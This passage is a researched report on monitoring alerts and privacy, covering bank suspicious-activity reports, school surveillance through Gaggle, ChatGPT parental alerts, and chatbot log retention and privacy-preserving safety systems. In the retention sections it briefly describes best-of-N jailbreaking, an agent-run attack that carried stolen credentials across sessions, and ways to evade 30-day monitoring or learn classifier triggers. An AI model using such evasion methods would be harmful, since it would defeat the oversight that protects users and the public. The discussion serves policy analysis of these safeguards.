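According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN and three other US banking regulators proposed rules in April 2026 that would have banks put more resources into higher-risk customers and activities. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

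This comes close to Takáts's advice, because a bank would have less to fear from missing a single transaction. But it may not reassure banks much while regulators still impose very large penalties. In August, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, a record fine for a securities broker.

Regulators also clarified in September what banks may tell customers. A bank still can't reveal a SAR, but it may say that it closed or restricted an account over suspected fraud, and it may ask where money came from. The law already allowed this. If banks do this, innocent customers will have a better chance to explain themselves before losing an account.

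An older proposal would raise the dollar amounts that trigger reports. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling them would have cut banks' SARs by 21% in 2018. Police objected that they would lose information. The change would remove reports on small amounts whether or not they were well supported, so it might do little for precision.

New software could increase the number of reports again. A specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more SARs, but "not necessarily better" ones. Takáts gave the same warning about technology in general. In the example above, halving the cost of a report would halve the fine at which the bank starts to report everything.

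### What an AI company can borrow

The cost rule and the use of different thresholds for different responses also apply to chatbots. Weak evidence can usually justify a fallback like the one Anthropic used for Fable 5, but a ban or a police referral under OpenAI's standard needs much stronger evidence. Like banks, AI companies have limited investigator time, so they should also rank flags by the harm a review could prevent. The law on child abuse material and the lawsuits over missed threats already give AI companies the same reason to report too much that banks have.

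The numbers needed to set a threshold are much harder to estimate for AI conversations than for bank payments. The loss from a stolen card is roughly the amount spent, whereas the harm from a conversation about a virus could be nothing or a catastrophe. Banks can also compare a suspicious payment with a customer's income and past spending, while a chatbot company often knows little about a user beyond the text of the conversation.

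Banks' monitoring of their own employees' messages is a closer parallel to monitoring AI conversations. RegTech Analyst's *Reducing false positives in AI risk detection*, which draws on advice from a software vendor, states that real misconduct often makes up less than 0.01% of these messages. At that base rate, a classifier with the error rates of the earlier chatbot example would have a precision of at most 9%. But a bank can at least check a suspicious message against trades and client records.

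The greatest difference between bank fraud and misuse of a chatbot is that chatbot conversations have no equivalent of a confirmed fraudulent payment. A bank can ask a cardholder whether she made a purchase, and she has reason to answer truthfully because she wants the thief caught. If a chatbot company asked a user whether he planned to misuse an answer, an honest novelist and a would-be attacker would both say no. Asking would help only if the account had been stolen, because the owner could then say that someone else wrote the messages.

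Without confirmed cases, the company can't check whether a score of 5% means a 5% chance of misuse. It can have reviewers label a sample of conversations and adjust the classifier to match their judgements, but the scores would then predict what a reviewer would decide, much as a bank's alerts predict what its investigators will report.

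## Monitoring of students and teenagers: what happened after each alert

A school can call a student in and ask about an alert the same day, whereas a bank seldom learns whether a money-laundering alert was right. Some schools therefore have a record of what each alert turned out to be. The most detailed public example is from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district began using a monitoring service called Gaggle in November 2023.

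### From a student's screen to a principal's phone

Gaggle's software scans what students write, send, search for and store on school accounts and devices at any hour, and its staff help review the results. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* describes three levels of concern. For minor offences such as swearing, Gaggle only keeps a record. "Questionable content" produces a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators. Signs of suicide, violence or another serious danger trigger an immediate phone call, text and email.

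In the first few weeks Gaggle made 408 detections and sent 188 alerts, of which nine were urgent. Many alerts arrived outside school hours. Some went to mental-health staff who had received no training and didn't know what the messages were. Even when an alert correctly identified suicidal thoughts, these staff could do little until they had spoken to the parents, because state law requires parental consent for a mental-health evaluation. The superintendent apologised and said some alerts could wait until the next workday.

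One alert about threatening language in a student's email led to a brief lockdown at a high school. Officials decided that nobody had made a threat, but the district said the system had "worked as intended", so it didn't count the false alarm as an error.

The district's old keyword filter, which was still running, produced 546,572 detections in the same weeks, about 1,340 for every one of Gaggle's. A district spokesperson said most of the filter's detections were false. Gaggle saved staff a great deal of reading, but these totals don't show whether it missed students whom the old filter caught.

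### How officials judged 1,200 alerts

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an analysis of records that the Associated Press obtained from the Lawrence school district. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

Precision was therefore a little over a third, by the officials' judgement. That is far higher than in the earlier chatbot example, partly because Gaggle looks for things that are much more common than weapons work. Its "questionable content" includes cyberbullying, pornography and violent stories. The 400 or so alerts that officials took seriously may include bullying messages, so they can't be counted as 400 students in danger.

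Homework accounted for roughly a quarter of the false alarms. Gaggle also flagged college essays in which applicants described their struggles, and it flagged one student for editing a friend's essay that contained the words "mental health". The principal's office summoned students from a photography class over suspected nudity in their pictures. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so the students could prove their innocence only because some had kept copies.

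These figures are public because the district tracked outcomes and reporters asked for them. They don't include recall, since nobody counted the students in trouble who triggered no alert.

### Jokes that led to arrest or suspension

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

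Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which leaves staff little time to read the messages that came before the threat. If schools applied the cost rule that banks can use, one flagged sentence would be enough to justify calling a girl's mother, but a night in a cell should need much stronger evidence.

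An Arizona case went further because the student never sent the message. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes a boy at home drafting an email to his English teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal called within the hour. His mother explained the joke and he had a spotless record, but the school still suspended him.

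Monitoring also covers what students type into chatbots. In DeLand, Florida, in 2025, Gaggle flagged a 13-year-old who had asked ChatGPT on a school device how to kill his friend in class. He told police he was trolling a friend who had annoyed him, and they arrested him.

### Claims that alerts have saved lives

Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The superintendent told the school board that staff "really believe" some alerts saved students' lives. They may well be right, since an adult who reaches a suicidal teenager in time can prevent a death. The board voted six to one in July 2024 to renew the contract for $53,411, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school board approves renewal of Gaggle software* (2024). At the alert rate in the AP's data, that is about $37 per alert, not counting staff time.

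However, staff can't know what a student would have done without the alert, and the only attempt to count prevented suicides produced an implausible figure. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, Budington asked the Lawrence district for any audit of the software's effectiveness or bias, and the district had none. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey of educators, including 209 of its customers. They reported that monitoring had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years.

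In a district of 20,000 students, that would be 100 suicides prevented in two years. About 10 in every 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide each year, so even if every student were in that age group, the district would expect about four deaths in two years. If the claim were true, there would be about 25 times as many deaths without monitoring. Respondents probably counted every student they had helped after a worrying message.

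The same arithmetic makes monitoring hard to evaluate. A district that averages two suicides a year would have none in about one year in seven by chance, so no single district can tell from its own deaths whether monitoring works. Researchers would need to compare many schools that start monitoring at different times, and include more common outcomes such as hospital visits for self-harm. A 2023 review by the research organisation RAND found little evidence of either benefits or harms, and no study that had comprehensively tested the effect on youth suicide. No controlled evaluation has settled the question since then.

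A drastic response doesn't prove that an alert was right, either. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 of them, about one in seven, led to a child's involuntary hospitalisation. Some of those children may have been in great danger. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic, so a false alarm could seriously harm a child who wasn't at risk.

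### Which students get flagged

About 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, according to an investigation by the AP and The Seattle Times, reproduced in Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, about one in four students were. One girl there had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. Young artists may have more problems than other teenagers, but they also write and draw more about dark subjects.

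Gaggle dropped "gay" and "lesbian" from its trigger words in early 2023 after critics argued that the words singled out LGBTQ students. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, LGBTQ students were more likely than others to report that monitoring had got them or someone they knew into trouble. This suggests that monitoring gets LGBTQ students into trouble more often, but several friends may have reported the same incident, and the survey didn't measure whether the alerts were justified.

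A better test would compare how often officials dismiss alerts about different groups of students. If they dismissed 80% of alerts about gay students and 60% of those about everyone else, the extra alerts would be hard to defend as a response to greater need. Lawrence had already labelled its alerts as issues or non-issues, so it could have done much of this comparison.

### Whether students still ask for help

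There is even less evidence on help-seeking, and the most striking example is an allegation. Kautsch's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco* describes a test by student journalists in Lawrence, one of whom emailed their newspaper's adviser that she was worried about her mental health. According to the students' lawsuit, the adviser never received the email because Gaggle had seized it. If so, the software blocked a student's request for help from an adult she had chosen.

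A counsellor in Vancouver sees alerts more favourably, even mistaken ones, because they give her a chance to meet students she doesn't know. Alerts could plausibly lead some students to open up and teach others to keep quiet, but nobody has measured how many do either. The wider research on self-censorship mostly concerns adults.

Students also have reason to worry about who else will read what they write. When the reporters requested records from the Vancouver district, it accidentally sent them almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The Independent reports that anyone with the link could read them without a password.

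### Lawsuits and changes in Lawrence

Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, claiming that it searches everyone's files without suspicion and violates their rights to free speech and privacy. The district replied, among other things, that it had stopped using Gaggle. It had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, but its lawyers didn't mention the switch until reporters asked, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit*.

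The students have already won a dispute over public records about the switch. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees (figure from Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether the monitoring is legal. The jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027 (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026).

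The district says it needs such software to comply with laws like the Children's Internet Protection Act. The act requires schools that receive certain federal funds to filter the internet and monitor minors' online activity, but it explicitly doesn't require them to track any identifiable user, so a school could comply without reading a student's college essay.

The Arizona family's case is before a state trial court. Dunn thinks the boy has a strong claim, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) that schools have only limited power to punish what students say off campus. The school will presumably answer that he used its laptop and account, and that the ruling still allows schools to act on threats. But he deleted the joke, and nobody at school would otherwise have seen it, so it is a weak example of a threat.

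Public pressure has changed some practices without a court order. Lawrence adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts, and one board member said staff had fixed the notification process. In 2024 the district agreed to exempt student journalists from monitoring, though the plaintiffs say it never did. Broader reform has stalled. In October 2026 the school board ended its AI committee after four meetings. *Lawrence school district's AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (The Lawrence Times, 2026) reports that reaching that point had taken more than two years.

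### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI offers families a different kind of monitoring, which seems to err towards sending too few alerts. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation about suicide, self-harm or violence. In August 2026 OpenAI added eating disorders to these topics and launched a package of protections called ChatGPT for Teens. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes two ways in which Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts.

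In its standard test after the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the account of a fictional 13-year-old. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of these prompts should lead to the child being directed to crisis help. The linked parent received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on that subject, but neither gave the time of the conversation. The parent received no further alerts as the conversations continued.

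The two alerts for 251 prompts don't imply a recall of 0.8%, because all the prompts came from one account and a parent doesn't need a separate alert for each. A prompt can also warrant a helpline number without warranting a message to a parent. The delays in the round before the launch are more worrying. In that round, 990 prompts on another account produced two alerts, which came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

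The second test is more damaging to OpenAI because no parent received an alert, even though the testers explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an eating disorder. They played four teenagers, using more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

OpenAI objects that linking takes about three hours to take effect and that "the bulk" of the testing may have finished before then, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute found that some accounts had been past the three-hour mark and others hadn't, but it stood by its conclusions. If 13 accounts were past the mark, zero alerts would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the system catches at most about 21% of such conversations. If only three were, it could be catching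 up to 63%.

The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history, not on how serious one conversation is. That would explain the results, but so might the type of account, since the account that produced the two alerts was paid and the ones that produced none were free. OpenAI's explanation is a delay after accounts are linked, which means that a parent who links accounts on the evening she becomes worried gets no protection that night. OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the test.

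OpenAI also disputes the finding that ChatGPT failed to suggest outside help in more than a quarter of the replies that called for it. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that hotline information appears more often for under-18s in its larger-scale data. More hotline messages could reflect more conversations or more needless referrals. In the institute's test, ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though none of the prompts warranted them.

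A parent who receives no alert learns very little if the system misses most crises. Suppose 2% of linked teenagers are in crisis and the system alerts the parents of one in ten of those, with no false alarms. If a family receives no alert, the chance that their teenager is in crisis falls only from 2% to 1.8%. If the system caught 80% of crises, it would fall to 0.4%. Alert counts across many families are also hard to interpret. In one year, alerts concerned one in ten students in Vancouver's schools, while Polk County's safety programme received about one alert per 1,000 students a year. This difference doesn't mean that children in Vancouver are dozens of times as troubled.

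Some teenagers can't trigger an alert because they have no linked parent or signed up as adults. Testers spent a week using accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talking about middle school and saying they were 13. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says its age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals.

Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, quoted in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, wants OpenAI to publish how many chats it flags and reviews each day. Those numbers would measure its reviewers' workload, but parents also need to know how many crises the system misses. Lowering the alert threshold would catch more crises, but alerting a parent isn't always safe. For example, one of the institute's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old who lived with an abusive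 father, and an alert to a school counsellor would be better for her.

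## Keeping conversation logs: safety use, courts and alternatives

Retention, which means keeping prompts and replies after the model has answered, lets a company find misuse that no single message reveals. For example, the Youth AI Safety Institute suspects that ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on weeks of troubling conversations. If so, OpenAI can send them only because it has kept those conversations. Retention also creates a record that courts, police, hackers and the company's own staff may read.

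### Attacks that span many requests

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is ordinary, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

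Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and each of four kinds of question is ten times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such question raises the chance that the user is an attacker to about 1 in 10,000. If the four kinds of question are independent signals, asking all four raises it to about 1 in 11. A paid security tester might also ask all four in a normal week, but a longer record can clear the tester, for example if an earlier message describes the contract.

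A simpler case is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that discards every request after scoring it can't count the attempts.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites one such attack, which Anthropic documented in September and which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. This is good evidence that some misuse spans sessions, but a count of attacks that Anthropic caught only because it had stored logs would be better evidence for retention. An attacker who spread the work over two months, or over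 several providers, could still evade a system that looks back 30 days.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for "covered models", models whose abilities make misuse riskier, on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six. Anthropic added the latest two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, under which a provider stores no prompts or replies after processing a request. That arrangement always had exceptions. For instance, Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers and could keep content when the law required it or to combat misuse. If a customer turned on prompt caching, which reduces the processing of repeated prompts, Anthropic also briefly stored hashes of those prompts.

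To use Fable 5, these businesses had to turn on retention for the part of their account that ran it, though they could keep zero retention elsewhere. The rule also applied when they used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read conversation logs by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. Every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress.

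A log like this discourages snooping and helps prove it afterwards, but somebody has to check it, and it doesn't establish that a reviewer had a good reason to look. Eligible organisations can ask for their own access records and do some of the checking themselves.

Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. In 2025 the policy also let Anthropic keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

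A false positive therefore reduces privacy in two ways, because a stranger may read the conversation and the company may then store it for much longer. In the earlier chatbot example, the classifier flags about 100,000 harmless conversations a day. If a company kept every flagged conversation for two years, it would hold about 73 million harmless ones at any time, along with about 700,000 that were misuse. It could avoid most of this extra storage by returning a conversation to the 30-day schedule as soon as a reviewer dismissed the flag.

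### Customers who refused

DeepLearning.AI reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test for AI models, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because that would have left its secret questions on someone else's servers.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names banks, healthcare providers and law firms as unable to adopt the models. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows storage for a legitimate purpose and a limited time, so the article goes too far when it gives as one reason that storing the data would breach the GDPR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more convincing explanation. A company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal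 rules on storage and audits. Some firms also handle material, such as privileged legal documents, that only certain people may see.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could damage its business if competitors didn't follow, but called the rule "essential" for catching attacks that span many requests. OpenAI instead promised on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic was about to soften its rule, and Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September.

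CX Today's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets a business hold the logs itself. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for internal work.

For those customers, Anthropic was temporarily giving up a safeguard it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Criminals can steal even a well-vetted bank's credentials, and Anthropic's case for retention includes that kind of theft from business customers. It may have reasoned that a large bank is unlikely to attack anyone itself. Competition from OpenAI probably influenced the timing more than any new evidence about risk did.

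### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

The largest known disclosure of chatbot logs came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted real conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

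On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI then normally erased within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business traffic through the API. It didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. Wang refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to argue for users' privacy. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection to the order.

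The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep some of the data it had saved since April.

By then the publishers and OpenAI were arguing about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations.

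In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing details that identified users. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The judges accepted that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also said the chats differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had chosen to give their words to OpenAI.

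The publishers reasonably argued that a set containing only the conversations in which ChatGPT copied an article can't show how often it does so. Flagged conversations alone can't show how common misuse is for the same reason. But the loss of privacy fell almost entirely on people with no connection to the dispute. A court order limited who could read the sample and for what purpose. Removing names protects people less in chat logs than in most records, because users describe their jobs, illnesses and families in their own words.

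### Requests from governments

OpenAI's transparency reports count government requests for user data. Non-content requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and login times, while content requests are for conversations.

| Type of request | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 620 | 2.8 times |
| Content | 75 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |

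The total number of requests rose from 309 to 794. One request can cover several accounts. More users would account for some of the increase, and investigators learning that ChatGPT keeps useful records may explain the rest.

Among hundreds of millions of users, the chance that a government will ask about any one of them is small. Even if each of the 146 content requests had covered 1,000 conversations, together they would have covered less than 1% as many conversations as the Times case. But a government request can do much more harm to the individual, because it identifies a suspect and may lead to a prosecution.

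Stored prompts can also help investigators find a suspect. In October 2025 Forbes reported that investigators in a US child abuse case had used a warrant to seek information from OpenAI about whoever had typed particular prompts. The suspect had mentioned the prompts to an undercover agent, and one was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The investigators had good grounds for suspicion, but the same method could identify everyone who had asked a chatbot about abortion pills or a planned protest. It works only if the provider has kept the prompts.

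### Leaks and curious employees

Companies sometimes expose logs by accident. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

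In mid-2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches. Users had created links to share them and ticked a box that made them discoverable, though many apparently hadn't understood what the box did. OpenAI removed the option. Shorter retention would have reduced the damage at DeepSeek but not in this case, because these users had chosen to keep and share the chats.

In 2010 Google fired an engineer who had misused his access to look through the accounts of teenagers he knew, including their contact lists and chat transcripts. He had that access because his job was to keep Google's systems running, so rules about which reviewers may open a flagged conversation wouldn't have stopped him. A log of staff access that he couldn't alter might have exposed him sooner. Encrypting the data with a key that Google didn't hold would have prevented him from reading it.

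### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's new system moves the logs, and the job of reviewing them, to the customer. It works in five steps:

1. An employee of the customer, or an AI agent, sends Fable a request. The real-time classifiers still screen it.
2. The prompt and reply go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic and the cloud companies then keep no copy.
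3. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or signs of stolen credentials. On some cloud platforms the cloud company runs the software instead.
4. When it finds a pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or replies.
5. The customer's security team opens the matching conversations and decides what happened. It then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

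The customer's team is much better placed than Anthropic to correct a false positive, because it can look up whether a flagged engineer is a security tester or ask her manager. But as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer, rather than Anthropic, now has to staff the alert queue. The customer also pays for the storage.

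The design relies on the customer being honest. If a criminal group set up a company that qualified for the system, the group would receive the Safety Cases and could use them to learn what triggers a flag. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations and can still enforce its rules, but it would have to act without reading the conversations. Even an honest company may prefer not to report an embarrassing incident.

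It also protects the company's privacy rather than the employee's. If a worker asks Claude about a medical problem or a dispute with her boss and the conversation is falsely flagged, her employer's security team may read it. She might well have preferred that a stranger at Anthropic read it instead.

Anthropic opened a public beta of the system on 23 November. It runs on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. Customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that enables only one doesn't get all the protections above.

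### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's alternative also lets software look for patterns across requests, but OpenAI has a larger role in enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems read related conversations together, and the conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* adds that these systems discard the data after analysing it.

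If they detect a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, for example that it concerns a serious cyberattack. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to restrict the customer, but its staff still can't read the conversation. The one exception is that OpenAI still keeps images its systems flag as possible child abuse material, so that people can review and report them.

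Sending OpenAI the signal helps with dishonest customers, because they can't ignore an alert, but it makes false positives harder to correct. A label such as "cyber, high severity" fits both a break-in and a bank's test of its own security, and OpenAI's reviewers can't read the text to tell which. The customer can appeal, but may have to hand over some of the conversations it wanted to keep private. Tetali, the engineer who leads this kind of work at OpenAI, lists appeals among the unsolved problems in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

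OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to start a wider release and publish a technical white paper in September. Its product page now offers the system to businesses as part of a package called Private Intelligence, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese report from late November. The report doesn't mention the white paper.

Customers of either company need those technical details, because software has to decrypt an encrypted conversation before scanning it. As DeepLearning.AI's comparison points out, "Our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it." When the comparison came out, neither company had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit.

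### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to replace part of that promise with something a customer can test. It relies on processors that can run a program in a sealed area of memory, which the computer's owner can't inspect. The process has four stages:

1. The processor loads the program into the sealed area and computes a hash of it.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
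3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer trusts.
4. If they match, the customer sends an encrypted prompt that only the sealed program can decrypt, and receives an encrypted reply.

A match proves which program is running, but not that it protects privacy. If the program contained an abuse monitor that copied suspicious prompts to the provider, the attestation would still be valid. To check for this, outsiders would need to inspect the code and every update to it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, argues that private AI clouds fall short of end-to-end encryption because users still have to trust the chip maker, network operators and the abuse monitoring.

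The chips have weaknesses too. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most hackers don't have. The company that runs the data centre does have it, and the technology is supposed to keep that company out.

OpenAI began testing a service of this kind, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service is still in alpha and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. Private Inference is meant to work alongside Private Safety Processing, so that the model can answer a prompt and the monitor can check the exchange without OpenAI's staff seeing it.

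### Clio and aggregate analysis

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, reduces how much of the conversation logs people read, but doesn't change where the logs are stored. Claude is instructed to leave out private details when it summarises each conversation. The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person. Analysts then see entries such as "debugging web applications" and how common each one is.

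Anthropic staff compared Clio's groups with the classifiers' flags and found that the classifiers were wrongly flagging job seekers who had pasted in their own CVs, programmers with ordinary security questions, and people working out combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Staff also found misuse the classifiers had missed, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. None of the network's conversations looked like a clear violation by itself.

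Aggregate analysis is much less useful for the rarest and most dangerous misuse. A minimum group size protects privacy by hiding what only a few people do, but this can also hide someone planning a biological attack alone. Anthropic can relax the limits for safety investigations and let authorised staff trace a group back to accounts, but that gives up some of the privacy. Clio also doesn't remove the need for retention, since it has to read stored conversations.

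### Who sees what

The table compares these four systems with Anthropic's ordinary 30-day rule.

| System | Who can read conversations | Who learns of a flag | Who corrects a false positive | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention | Anthropic's software and approved reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic's reviewers | Very little, though some customers can see access records |
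| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, and the provider's software | The customer | The customer's security team | The customer can audit its own storage, but not the detection software |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, and OpenAI's software | The customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity | OpenAI, if the customer appeals with evidence | Little without technical details or an audit |
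| Private Inference | The customer, and programs in sealed hardware | Depends on the monitor it runs with | Depends on the monitor it runs with | Which program is running, if the chip is secure and the code is open to inspection |
| Clio | Claude, while staff normally see only summaries | Anthropic's safety staff | Staff who adjust the classifiers | The published method, but not its results on private data |

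If the logs move to a customer, a court can still order the customer to produce them. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could also obtain them. Real zero data retention is still the best protection against a demand like the one from the Times.

### What consumers can choose

Most chatbot users can't get any of the business options. OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic stores conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Consumers can delete a chat or start a temporary one, but OpenAI may keep either for up to 30 days, or longer if a court orders it. They can also opt out of having their conversations used for training, but OpenAI can still store and scan them.

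Some of this difference has a practical reason. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards needs a security team that can receive a flag about somebody else. A person with a private account has no such team, and sending the flag to the user would only warn an attacker.

That reason doesn't apply to OpenAI's approach, because the company receives a category and a severity, which it could act on without reading the chat. Cost and unfinished technology are probably larger obstacles. The OpenAI employee in charge of Private Inference calls it a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone", and Apple, Google and Meta already run some AI features for consumers on sealed hardware. People who don't want to wait can run an open model on their own computer, where no provider can log what they type or detect misuse.

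## Do people hold back when they know they are monitored?

People who can't stop a company from storing and scanning their conversations can still decide what to type. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech, reading or questions because they think someone is watching. This can harm people no classifier flags, and it is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decided not to ask.

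*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two theories of why people hold back when they know they are monitored. Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people mostly fear punishment and don't trust the legal system to recognise their innocence. Daniel Solove adds other fears, such as the stigma of being labelled a deviant or the risk that records will leak. More accurate classifiers and better appeals might ease the fear Schauer describes, but they would do little about those Solove adds, because a stored conversation can leak whether or not anyone flagged it.

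The best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Millions of people learned about the monitoring at about the same time, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

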